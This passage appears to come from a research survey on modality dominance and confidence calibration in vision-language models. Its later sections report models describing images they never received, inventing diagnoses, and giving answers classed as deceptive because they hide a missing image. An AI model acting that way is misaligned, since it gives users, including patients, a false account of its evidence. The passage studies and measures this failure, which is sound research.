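Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, proposed that such networks are greedy: they come to rely on the modality they learn from fastest and stop learning from the other. To measure this, they defined the conditional utilization rate of a modality as the share of accuracy that the network loses without it:

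utilization = (accuracy with both − accuracy with only the other) / accuracy with both

A network that recognized hand gestures from color video and depth measurements hardly used the color video. The rate was 0.63 for depth and 0.01 for color.

In another experiment, a network received each handwritten digit as two images, one gray and one in color. The color predicted the digit almost perfectly in training but poorly in the test. A network trained on the gray images alone scored 99%, while the joint network scored 45%. The joint network had learned the easy color cue but had not learned to use the shapes in its input properly. Later methods try to prevent this by rebalancing the training updates between modalities.

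Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved that a similar effect occurs in a simplified network with a separate encoder for each modality. Let Γ be how strongly an encoder responds to the feature that identifies a class. Early in training, each step changes it by roughly

Γ → Γ + η × A × Γ^(q−1)

where η is the step size, A is roughly constant and q is at least 3. A larger Γ therefore grows disproportionately faster. Suppose q is 3 and two encoders start at 0.0011 and 0.0010, with everything else equal. When the first reaches 1, the second is still at about 0.011. By then the network can fit the training data with the first modality, so little error remains to train the second encoder, which stays close to its random starting point.

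The network is more likely to learn the modality with the stronger signal, but the random starting values can lead it to learn the weaker one instead. The modality it learns can also differ between classes. The network reaches zero error on the training data either way, so training accuracy does not show that it has failed to learn a modality.

This does not strictly meet the earlier definition of modality dominance, which requires that the model can read the evidence it neglects. An encoder that has barely learned anything cannot read its input. The result is still similar for a user, because the answer depends on one modality when the other contains better evidence.

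### Models built on a pretrained language model

The theory of competition does not transfer directly to most vision-language models, because their modalities do not start from equal random values. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) therefore treats the imbalance in jointly trained classifiers and the overreliance on text in recent models as different failures. In the usual training process, as *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) describes it, developers first train only the projector on captioned images, leaving the vision encoder and the language model unchanged. Then they train the projector and the language model together on questions about images. The language model has already learned from a vast amount of text before it receives its first image.

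Recent experiments confirm that such a model can ignore evidence it is able to use. In *Words Speak Louder?*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to judge a speaker's sentiment from words, voice and face. It was right in 90% to 98% of cases when the three agreed, but in only 17% to 59% when the words were misleading and the voice or face was not. Without the words, the same model got 63% to 87% of these conflicts right. In the last third of the layers, the model's internal activity became more similar to its activity for the words alone. Larger language models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, did not solve the problem.

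Part of this difference arises because the researchers chose conflicts in which the words pointed to the wrong answer, so removing the words was bound to help. If words are usually the best guide to sentiment, even a model that weighs its inputs correctly will get some of these cases wrong. It should be less confident in these cases, but accuracy does not measure confidence.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta, tested whether the order of training matters. The researchers took language models trained on 0 to 800 billion tokens of text and gave each the same further training on text and images. The layers reserved for image tokens started from random values in every model. The longer a model had trained on text alone, the weaker the activity in these layers and the less it attended to the image tokens. The researchers called this "vision laziness".

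In a related experiment, models that started training on images later also scored worse on visual tests. That result is harder to interpret because the total amount of training was fixed, so a later start also meant less visual data. A model that began with 800 billion tokens of text had only 100 billion tokens of visual data left, compared with 500 billion for a model trained on images from the start. The experiment with equal visual training avoids this problem, but it measured activity and attention, and neither shows which source a model would follow when sources conflict.

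In the same study, adding text to a fixed amount of visual data improved results on every group of visual tests, so text training is not harmful in itself. The trouble seems to come from learning language first and vision much later. *Let ViT Speak* (Fang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion, that starting from a pretrained language model does not necessarily produce a better vision encoder.

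Another possible cause is that the language model's attention mechanism is poorly suited to image tokens. The model computes attention weights by comparing one token's query with the keys of other tokens. *MaLoRA* (2025) argues that the keys of image tokens lie outside the range the language model learned to handle, which distorts how much attention those tokens get.

Training questions can also reward a model for relying on its prior. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) first trained models on questions about images with the images removed, and then trained them normally. Their scores improved, apparently because they had become better at answering from general knowledge. The paper advises against this as standard practice, because a model should notice a missing image instead of learning to answer anyway. Ordinary training can create the same incentive whenever the text of a question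 makes the answer easy to guess.

Not every model built on a language model favors text. In the tests by Barua and colleagues, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V gave images more weight than text on every dataset. *Dynamic Mixture of Curriculum LoRA Experts for Continual Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2025) found that further training changed the language model more on some tasks and the vision encoder more on others. Late training on images may weaken the evidence that a model extracts from a picture, or it may lower the weight the model gives that evidence. To tell these apart, researchers would have to fit that weight for models that differ only in when they were first trained on images.

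## Why calibrated confidence can still ignore the evidence

A model that gives its prior too much weight can still be perfectly calibrated. In the extreme case, the model doesn't use the image at all. When asked to name the bird on a pirate's shoulder, it always answers "parrot" with 95% confidence. If 95 of 100 pictures show parrots, 95% of its answers are right, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. Its AUROC is 0.5, because the five wrong answers have the same confidence as the right ones.

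On a new set of pictures, 30% of which show other birds, the model's accuracy falls to 70%. Its confidence stays at 95%, even when it is wrong, because it depends only on the question. The ECE rises to 0.25. The model was calibrated on the first set only because the share of parrots there matched its confidence.

A model can do the same with any set of questions. Let a(q) be the most common right answer to question q, and suppose the model always gives this answer with confidence

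c(q) = P(a(q) is right | q)

A model that ignores the image can still have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0, as long as a share c of the answers it gives with confidence c are right. The ECE formula compares confidence with accuracy and does not include the image.

In the pirate example, the AUROC of 0.5 is a warning sign, and Ferdous recommends AUROC over ECE when confidence hardly varies. But a model can also get a good AUROC without using the images. Suppose a test has 100 questions about pirates' birds, where "parrot" is right 95% of the time, and 100 about garden birds, where "sparrow" is right 55% of the time. A model that always gives these answers, with 95% and 55% confidence, has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.77. Its AUROC is good because it is more confident on the pirate questions, which are easier to guess, even though it cannot tell a picture of a parrot from a picture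 of an eagle.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example for text models. A model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the first question right nine times and gives all ten answers a confidence score of 1. It gets the second right once and gives all ten answers a score of 0. The AUROC over all twenty answers is 0.9, but within each question it is 0.5.

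### Calibration, ranking and evidence sensitivity

A list of answers, with the confidence and correctness of each, is enough to compute both calibration and how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Evidence sensitivity is how much an answer or its confidence changes when the relevant evidence is removed or altered, so measuring it requires running the model again on the changed input.

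The table shows four imaginary models, each right on 95 of 100 pictures, of which 95 show parrots and 5 show eagles. The three models that use the bird's appearance make their errors on five blurred pictures. The last column gives each model's accuracy on a set with 30% eagles and the same number of blurred pictures.

| Model | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy with 30% eagles |
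|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "parrot" | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0.5 | 70% |
| Looks at the bird, fixed confidence | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0.5 | 95% |
| Looks, less confident when the picture is blurred | 70% | 50% | 0.31 | 1 | 95% |
| Looks, more confident when the picture is blurred | 70% | 90% | 0.33 | 0 | 95% |

The model that always answers "parrot" and the model that uses the image but reports a fixed confidence get identical scores on the original pictures, so they can only be told apart by changing the pictures. The fixed-confidence model also shows that an answer can depend on the image even when the confidence doesn't. The last model's confidence does change with the image, but in the wrong direction, so confidence can respond to the evidence and still not be useful.

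Real models show similar splits. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-4B answered 92% of the questions correctly on CLEVR, a test with pictures of simple objects. Its stated confidence had an excellent ECE of 0.025, but its AUROC was 0.517, which means the confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than guessing.

Developers can improve calibration without improving how confidence scores rank answers. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang et al., 2026) includes a step that adds the same constant to the log-odds of every confidence score, so that average confidence equals accuracy. The order of the scores stays the same, and so does the AUROC. This step uses only the model's overall accuracy, and no information about individual images.

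Calibration and ranking can move in opposite directions. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) removed phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" from a text model's reasoning before it stated its confidence. On trivia questions, calibration worsened (ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.109), while ranking improved (AUROC rose from 0.782 to 0.837). The model almost always stated either 95% or 65% confidence after the change. Both figures were too high, but the answers at 95% were usually right and those at 65% were usually wrong.

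*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) compares methods of getting confidence scores from text models, after temperature scaling. The best-calibrated method, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.005, was the worst at distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. It scored the right answer above the wrong one in only 52.2% of pairs, compared with 62.3% for a method with an ECE of 0.030.

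### Stated confidence across vision-language models

Most vision-language models are not even calibrated. Xuan and colleagues compared stated confidence in three groups of models: those that use images within their reasoning, those that reason mainly in text, and ordinary models trained to follow instructions. The table gives the ECE for two models from each group:

| Model | Group | MMMU-Pro | Visual SimpleQA | MathVista | MathVision |
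|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Reasons with images | 0.047 | 0.085 | 0.242 | 0.111 |
| o4-mini | Reasons with images | 0.174 | 0.069 | 0.388 | 0.327 |
| o1 | Reasons in text | 0.245 | 0.145 | 0.474 | 0.447 |
| Kimi-VL Thinking | Reasons in text | 0.433 | 0.476 | 0.475 | 0.598 |
| GPT-4.1 | Ordinary | 0.321 | 0.275 | 0.485 | 0.535 |
| Kimi-VL Instruct | Ordinary | 0.492 | 0.421 | 0.482 | 0.612 |

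The models that reason with images were the best calibrated on all four tests. Higher accuracy does not explain this on MathVista, where every model scored between 42% and 50%. The advantage of reasoning in text is smaller and less consistent. Kimi-VL's reasoning version was slightly better calibrated than its ordinary version on three of these tests, but worse on Visual SimpleQA, a test of factual questions about images. The only models tested that reason with images were o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI has not published how it trained them, so the cause of their advantage is unknown.

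Xuan and colleagues also gave models the same problems as images and as text, for example a function as a graph and as a formula. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-VL 72B had an ECE of 0.008 with text and 0.353 with images. It answered 60.3% of the image versions correctly, so if the whole error came from overconfidence, its average confidence was about 96%. These results are consistent with a model that is nearly certain in both formats, and so looks well calibrated on the text versions, which are easy for it, and badly calibrated on the images, which it often misreads.

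o3's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.075 with text and 0.088 with images. It was also the only model that was even moderately calibrated on a set of puzzles that the leading models solved less than 10% of the time. Its confidence must therefore vary with the task, but ECE does not measure whether it also varies with what a particular image contains.

### Stated confidence and the model's own reasoning

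Yang and colleagues tested whether a model's stated confidence depends on what it writes before it answers. They compared Qwen3-VL-4B with a version trained to state better-calibrated confidence using Xiao and colleagues' method. Both models describe the image, reason about it, give an answer and state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10.

For the first experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the description, the reasoning or the answer with an alternative and looked at the probability of each confidence value. They measured the change by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap, and counted a divergence of up to 0.1 as almost no change. The table shows how often this happened on four mathematics tests:

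| Part replaced | Original model | After calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

Calibration training made confidence less responsive to all three parts. The alternative descriptions were meant to be accurate and to support the same answer, so replacing one with another should hardly change confidence, and the figures for descriptions do not show a failure. The figures for answers are more worrying, because two different answers cannot both be right, though both can be wrong.

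The limit of 0.1 also allows sizable shifts in confidence. Suppose a model states a confidence of 9 with 90% probability and 2 otherwise, and after a replacement the probability of 9 drops to 60%. Its average confidence falls from 83% to 62%, but the divergence is 0.09, which still counts as almost no change.

In the second experiment, Yang and colleagues blocked attention to hide 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the model's description and reasoning from it when it stated its confidence. Confidence fell slightly as they hid more, then rose again when they hid everything. If the model were checking its reasoning, one might expect confidence to keep falling.

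A less damaging explanation is that text with random gaps may look like bad reasoning, while a model given no reasoning can still compare its answer with the question and the image. Kumaran and colleagues found that in text models, confidence forms from the answer's tokens before the model is asked to state it, and the model retrieves it later. A vision-language model that works this way could state a sensible confidence without rereading its reasoning.

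The third experiment used the model's own expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me recheck". These occurred in 22.5% of the original model's responses and 57.2% of the trained model's. Yang and colleagues cut the reasoning off just before such a phrase and again at the end of the sentence containing it, and each time asked the model how confident it was in the same final answer. Confidence changed by no more than two percentage points in 78.5% of cases for the original model and 49.0% for the trained one. Neither model became systematically less confident. In one example, the original model expressed doubt six times, gave a wrong answer and stated a confidence of 9 out of 10.

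Confidence need not fall every time a model rechecks its work, since rechecking can confirm a result. But Yoon and colleagues found that self-correction helps calibration in text models. Reasoning models had better-calibrated stated confidence than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 comparisons. When the researchers removed the changes of direction and rejected alternatives from one model's reasoning, its calibration error (ECE) on trivia questions rose from 0.042 to 0.161, about the same as with no reasoning. The two studies used different models and tasks, so it is unclear whether images account for the difference in their findings.

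### The trajectory-grounding score

Yang and colleagues turned their experiments into two measures, which they call trajectory-grounding scores. A trajectory is everything the model writes before its confidence: the description, the reasoning and the answer. Let μ be the average of the confidence values from 0 to 1, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Then

TGS-self = average of [μ(reasoning visible) − μ(reasoning hidden)]

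TGS-pair = average of [μ(correct version) − μ(version with one error)]

In the first score, "reasoning" includes the description, and the answer stays visible. For the second score, a large model wrote correct trajectories for about 18,000 questions from ten tests. The researchers then introduced one error at a time, such as a wrong color in the description, a wrong step in the reasoning or a wrong answer. Both scores can range from −1 to 1, and a pair score of 0.05 means that confidence is five percentage points higher for the correct version. These are the averages over the ten tests:

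| Model | ECE | AUROC | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.432 | 0.537 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| Same, after calibration training | 0.116 | 0.764 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.402 | 0.561 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| Same, after calibration training | 0.081 | 0.768 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

The training greatly improved both calibration and ranking, while both trajectory-grounding scores fell. TGS-self is negative for both models, but it is statistically distinguishable from zero only for the larger one, and only barely.

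TGS-self also has a flaw as a measure of dependence. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% confidence when its reasoning is hidden. When the reasoning is visible, it gives 90% to the two thirds of answers with sound reasoning and 30% to the rest. If these figures are calibrated, the average is still 70%, so TGS-self is 0 even though the reasoning changes the confidence in every case. A perfectly calibrated model would always score 0. The fall in TGS-self may therefore partly reflect better calibration, because the original models were overconfident.

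TGS-pair does not have this problem, since the researchers know which version contains the error. The score fell only slightly in the smaller model and more clearly in the larger one. The largest drop was on GQA, an additional visual reasoning test, where the larger model's TGS-pair score fell from 0.145 to 0.011 while its ECE improved from 0.338 to 0.246.

A perfect model would not score 1 on TGS-pair either. When the error is in the description or the reasoning, the final answer is still right, so confidence in it need not drop sharply. Some errors are also hard to find. When another vision-language model judged a sample of the pairs, it identified the faulty version in only 72% to 76% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. But a model that noticed half of the errors and lowered its confidence by 40 points each time would score 0.20, more than twice the highest average in the table.

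### Changing the image itself

These experiments show a weak link between confidence and the written reasoning. None of them changed the image, so they don't show how strongly confidence is linked to the image.

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, tested the image directly. For each question, software located the object in question and blurred that region. The measure of sensitivity compares the probability p of each possible next token before the blur with its probability p′ afterward:

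sensitivity = Σ p × log(p / p′)

Zhang called a case insensitive if the result was below 0.05. For a question with two possible answers, an answer given at 99% would then stay above about 92% after the relevant region was blurred. Across six open models and three tests of visual perception, 40% to 97% of cases were insensitive, including some confident errors. Zhang shows six questions that three models all answered wrongly with a token confidence above 0.99, and the blur had almost no effect on their outputs.

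These percentages do not measure how often models ignore images. When Zhang blurred the whole picture for one model, the share of insensitive cases fell from about 42% to 6%. The model was using the image, though often not the region the software had selected. The software may have picked the wrong region, or the rest of the picture may have been enough to answer the question.

Low sensitivity does not reliably indicate an error either. On POPE, which asks whether an object is present, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong in 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of cases and in none of the most sensitive fifth. On MMVP, a test of visual details, it was wrong less often in the least sensitive fifth (15%) than in the most sensitive (25%). Stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with sensitivity on POPE, with correlations from −0.08 to 0.05 across all six models.

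Token confidence can follow visual evidence closely when the task is simple. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two patches had more contrast, which of two circles was larger and whether a shape was round. They measured confidence as the difference between the scores of the two possible answers. This difference grew as the evidence in the image became stronger.

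They also made many images of equal difficulty that varied only in irrelevant details, such as random noise. Among these, the models were more often right when the difference was larger, so their confidence reflected more than the task's difficulty. On harder questions about blurred CLEVR scenes, the amount of blur and this difference together predicted errors better than blur alone.

These results show that token confidence can reflect the image. But a model has no strong prior about which of two patches has more contrast, so the tasks don't test what happens when a prior conflicts with the evidence. The results also provide little information about stated confidence, which can differ from token confidence.

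### Confidence based on difficulty

One could object that it is reasonable for a model's confidence to reflect how hard a type of question is. If the model is right about 95% of the time on one kind of question and 55% on another, those figures are useful even if it cannot identify which of its answers are wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that token confidence in text models mostly works this way. In all five models they tested, it separated easy questions from hard ones better than it separated right from wrong answers to the same question. Information about difficulty appeared early in the response, while the weaker information about correctness was concentrated near the end.

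The objection is correct when the model has no better evidence, as when a photograph is too dark to show the bird. But when a sharp picture shows an eagle, the model's confidence in "parrot" should fall close to zero, even if questions about pirates' birds are usually easy.

Difficulty also cannot explain the low TGS-pair scores. The question and the image are the same in both versions of a pair, so a model whose confidence depended only on difficulty would score exactly 0. The models Yang and colleagues tested scored between 0.05 and 0.09, so they do respond to errors in what they read, but only weakly.

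## Confidence when an input is missing, degraded or contradicted

Researchers can also test a model's confidence by removing the image. Suppose a user asks which bird is on the pirate's shoulder, but the picture fails to upload. The model should say that there is no picture. It could add that the bird may be a parrot, since pirates usually have parrots, as long as it makes clear that this is a guess. If it describes a green parrot with a hooked beak, its confidence cannot come from the image.

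### Describing images that do not exist

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models often describe images they never received, without expressing any doubt. The paper calls such a response a "mirage". It differs from an ordinary hallucination, in which the model gets details wrong, because the model is wrong about having an image at all. Even a correct answer therefore comes with a false account of how the model reached it.

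The Phantom-0 test has 200 questions in 20 categories, including X-rays, license plates, birds and paintings. Each question refers to an image that was not provided. The researchers sent the questions without further instructions and had GPT-5 judge whether each response mentioned the missing image or showed any uncertainty. The share of responses that did neither, called the mirage rate, averaged more than 60% for the models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

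The invented details were often specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas license plate that read "BYR 3342" and a crowd of ninety-eight people. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

Instructions that developers commonly add made the problem worse. When the researchers told the models to base their statements on visual evidence in the data, most had mirage rates of 90% to 100%. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rates sharply. The models had pointed out missing images more often in the companies' own chat applications, but this line removed most of that advantage. The false line gives a model some reason to believe that an image exists, but no reason to describe what the image shows.

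The mirage rate is based on GPT-5's judgment of whether a response expresses doubt. Asadi and colleagues did not ask for a confidence figure in this test, so the results do not show whether the models would have stated 60% or 95%.

### A bias toward serious diagnoses

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. Each prompt stated that one image was attached, but none was, and the researchers repeated it 200 times. "Normal" and responses without a diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. The diseases included heart attacks and melanoma, which need urgent treatment. If an image gets lost in a hospital's automated system, an invented diagnosis could end up in a patient's report.

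The bias may arise because the medical images people publish and discuss show disease more often than ordinary examinations do. A model that learned from such material would tend to predict disease even without an image.

Each response sounds sure, but the diagnosis changes from one run to the next, which suggests the model is uncertain. Asking several times could therefore expose the missing image. This would not work where the prior is strong, because the answers would all agree. A model that expects pirates to have parrots, for example, would invent a parrot every time.

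### High scores without images

Answers based on a mirage are often correct. Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six standard tests without the images and without mentioning that they were missing. They then calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The models averaged 70% to 80%, and they tended to score highest on medical tests. In their reasoning, they described visual details just as they did with real images, so neither their accuracy nor their reasoning showed that the images were missing.

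The table shows three of the models on three of the tests. The scores are calculated from the numbers of correct answers that Asadi and colleagues report. The last column gives accuracy with images on a "cleaned" test, from which they removed every question that any of the three models had answered correctly without the image.

| Test | Model | Without images (%) | With images (%) | Mirage score (%) | Cleaned test, with images (%) |
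|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 63 | 67.1 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 73 | 68.2 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 55 | 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 67 | 41.1 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 75 | 39.1 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 49 | 52.3 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 71 | 15.4 |
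| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 71 | 22.1 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 47 | 23.2 |

Asadi and colleagues write that in every case, the models' accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy they gained from the images. That would require a mirage score above 50%, but Gemini 3 Pro falls slightly short on the two biomedical tests. It has the highest accuracy with images and the lowest without them on all three tests, so it benefits most from the images.

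Guessing also raises the mirage score. One of the six tests, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions about medical scans. A model that is right 70% of the time with the scans and guesses at random without them would have a mirage score of 71%. On the free-form questions of Singla and colleagues, where guessing hardly helps, Qwen3.5-9B would have a score of only 13%. Some of the accuracy without images may also come from familiarity with the tests, because Gemini 3 Pro did better when the prompt named the test.

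Cleaning removed the questions that models had guessed correctly, leaving about a quarter of the total. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 was right 15.4% of the time, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. This is consistent with a model that keeps following a misleading prior after it receives the image. But cleaning selects for such errors by keeping the questions where the models' guesses were wrong, and those questions may also be harder. The low scores therefore do not show how often models ignore images on the full test.

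### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice test about chest X-rays. Like the previous section's imaginary model that always answers "parrot", it answered without using the picture. On test questions that were not public, Asadi's model outperformed all the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

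The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it probably had not seen the questions earlier. The text-only model must have learned which answers tend to go with which wordings. A high score on ReXVQA is therefore poor evidence that a model can read an X-ray. The radiologists had not trained on the test's patterns, so their lower score does not mean that the X-rays were useless to them. In a hospital, where the questions would follow different patterns, the text-only model would probably lose most of its advantage.

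### Answering normally and being told to guess

To find questions that do not need an image, test designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this underestimates what the model can do without the image. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three tests in the table when it was told that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess than when it was not told. On MMMU-Pro, it scored lower with this prompt in 23 subjects, higher in five and the same in two.

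Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model relies on general knowledge and eliminates implausible options when told to guess, and that it also uses subtle patterns in the questions when it proceeds as if it had an image. They present this as a hypothesis, since they did not examine the model's internal activity. The added instruction to guess also asked the model to rely on its knowledge and explain its choice, and either request could have changed the answers.

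Whatever the cause, the comparison shows that GPT-5.1 can treat an image as missing when told that it is. In Phantom-0, the models often do not check for themselves. In a companion study on heart images, Asadi's group added a controlling program that compares a model's answers with those it gives without the image. The individual models still produced mirages, but the system as a whole no longer did, and its diagnoses were as accurate as before.

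### OpenAI's tests with the images removed

OpenAI had been testing for the same failure before *Mirage* appeared. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a version of CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, with all the images removed. OpenAI counts an answer as deceptive if it hides the fact that the image is missing. The older model o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time, and GPT-5 Thinking did so 9% of the time. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on some requests with important content removed and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them.

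The improvement did not carry over to later versions. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in December for GPT-5.2, gives these deception rates:

| Required output | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient format | 34.1% | 54% |

OpenAI attributes part of the increase to prompts with strict formats, such as "Only output an integer". An integer leaves no room to mention a missing image, and GPT-5.2 gave priority to the format. This explains why it invented answers much more often with strict formats than with lenient ones. But even with lenient formats, which allowed it to mention the problem, its rate was 20 percentage points higher than GPT-5.1's. Strict formats do not necessarily cause more invented answers, since GPT-5.1 had almost the same rate with both formats.

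Strict formats are common when another program reads the output, and in that case people might not notice that an image is missing. A developer can avoid the conflict by allowing a value such as "no image" in the format.

In real conversations, the share of deceptive responses fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.1 to 1.6% with GPT-5.2. An average over ordinary conversations can therefore improve while the response to missing images gets worse. The same caution applies to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) and the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), which estimate deception from representative conversations, where missing images are probably rare. The GPT-5.4 card also reports that GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for more context in health conversations when information might be missing. In September 2026, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better than earlier models at asking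 questions when the answer could change the outcome.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a broader test for "input hallucinations", part of which uses prompts that refer to missing context. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the results, Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.8% on this part, compared with 80.8% for the best earlier model, Sonnet 4.6. These scores suggest that the failure is not inevitable, but they cover missing context in general, so they cannot be compared directly with the rates for missing images.

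### Replacing the image with a description

Sometimes a model receives a description in place of the image. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, tested this with LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, on 4,500 questions about photographs. The model first wrote a detailed description of each photograph without seeing the question, then answered from the description alone. In a third condition, an image generator turned the description back into a picture, and the model answered from that.

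Kim and colleagues measured token confidence, and found that the model was mostly overconfident. If the whole calibration error came from overconfidence, average confidence equals accuracy plus the expected calibration error (ECE), which gives the last column:

| Input with the question | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 88.3% | 0.088 | 97% |
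| Description | 72.3% | 0.254 | 98% |
| Picture generated from the description | 84.4% | 0.149 | 99% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the model needs some visual input for its confidence to be reliable. The last column suggests a simpler explanation, that confidence hardly changed. Calibration got worse with the description because accuracy fell by 16 percentage points, and improved with the generated picture because accuracy recovered.

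Accuracy recovered even though the generated picture was based only on the description. LLaVA may be better at answering from pictures than from long texts, or the image generator may add typical details, such as a blue sky, that are often correct.

The same pattern appeared on ScienceQA, a test of school science questions. When Kim and colleagues removed all the images, accuracy fell from 54.5% to 48.6%, and expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.305 to 0.377. By the same calculation, average confidence rose slightly, from about 85% to 86%.

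On questions that never had images, LLaVA did considerably worse than Vicuna, the language model it was built from. LLaVA was right 39.8% of the time, with an ECE of 0.420, compared with 53.9% and 0.201 for Vicuna. Training on images had apparently damaged the model's ability to work from text. The newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost much less accuracy, scoring 81.0% against 83.4% for its language model, although its ECE was 0.078 against 0.034. Part of that difference may come from training to follow instructions, which only the vision-language version in this comparison had received.

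### Filling in the missing image

Kim and colleagues propose adding a small network, the Latent Imagination Module, that reads the text and produces substitutes for the missing image embeddings. They trained it on 2,000 text questions with known answers and left LLaVA unchanged. On new questions of the same kind, accuracy rose from 39.8% to 62.2%, and the ECE fell from 0.420 to 0.037. By comparison, temperature scaling lowered the ECE to 0.095 without changing accuracy.

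The improvement probably comes from the module learning to prepare LLaVA for multiple-choice questions, not from recreating the missing image. On ScienceQA, LLaVA was right 56.8% of the time with substitutes for every image and 54.5% with the real images. A substitute made from the text cannot contain more information about an image than the image itself. Kim and colleagues found that blank images and random embeddings did not help, but these were not trained on correct answers, so the result does not rule out this explanation.

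Filling in a missing image could be harmful when the question is about that particular image. If a user asks which bird is on the pirate's shoulder, an imagined bird adds no evidence. The model's confidence may become better calibrated on average, but the user still needs to know that the image is missing.

### Dark, blurred and compressed photographs

A degraded image is harder to handle than a missing one because it still contains some evidence. A model's confidence should fall as that evidence gets weaker, until the model has only its prior. Ferdous, whose food photographs were the earlier example of failed temperature scaling, tested how well two small models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, lower their confidence in this way. The study used six kinds of damage that occur with phone cameras, such as blur and glare, at three levels each, and each model answered 100 questions per condition.

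Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence was always between 87% and 90%, whatever the damage. As in Ferdous's other study of this model, token confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better, but not in very dark photographs:

| Photographs | Accuracy | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong glare | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Strong motion blur | 93% | 0.57 | 0.96 |
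| Shrunk and enlarged again | 92% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Moderately dark | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Very dark | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Ferdous concludes that such models contain information about their own errors that their stated confidence does not express. Although there were 1,900 answers per model, the evidence for this is limited because the model made few errors. On undamaged photographs, the AUROC was 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for token confidence, but accuracy was 99%, so both figures depend on a single wrong answer. The damaged photographs in the table provide better evidence for the same conclusion, with 7 to 13 errors in each of the first four rows.

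SmolVLM's results were weaker. The AUROC of its token confidence ranged from 0.54 to 0.96, and several results were too uncertain to distinguish from guessing. Its stated confidence could not be compared because the model gave a usable number in only one of five trial attempts.

Both kinds of confidence failed on the very dark photographs. Qwen2-VL's stated confidence was only 3 percentage points lower than on undamaged photographs, and its token confidence only 6 points lower. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 97% to 42%, and its token confidence was no longer reliably better than guessing. A threshold on confidence would therefore let most of these errors through. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the image reaches the model. For darkness, the check could simply measure average brightness.

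### When losing a modality raises confidence

Concern about this problem predates today's vision-language models. Ma and colleagues measured how often multimodal classifiers violate their principle, described earlier, that confidence should not rise when a modality is removed. They removed randomly chosen modalities one at a time until only one was left, and counted how often a removal increased confidence. They call this frequency the violating ranking rate.

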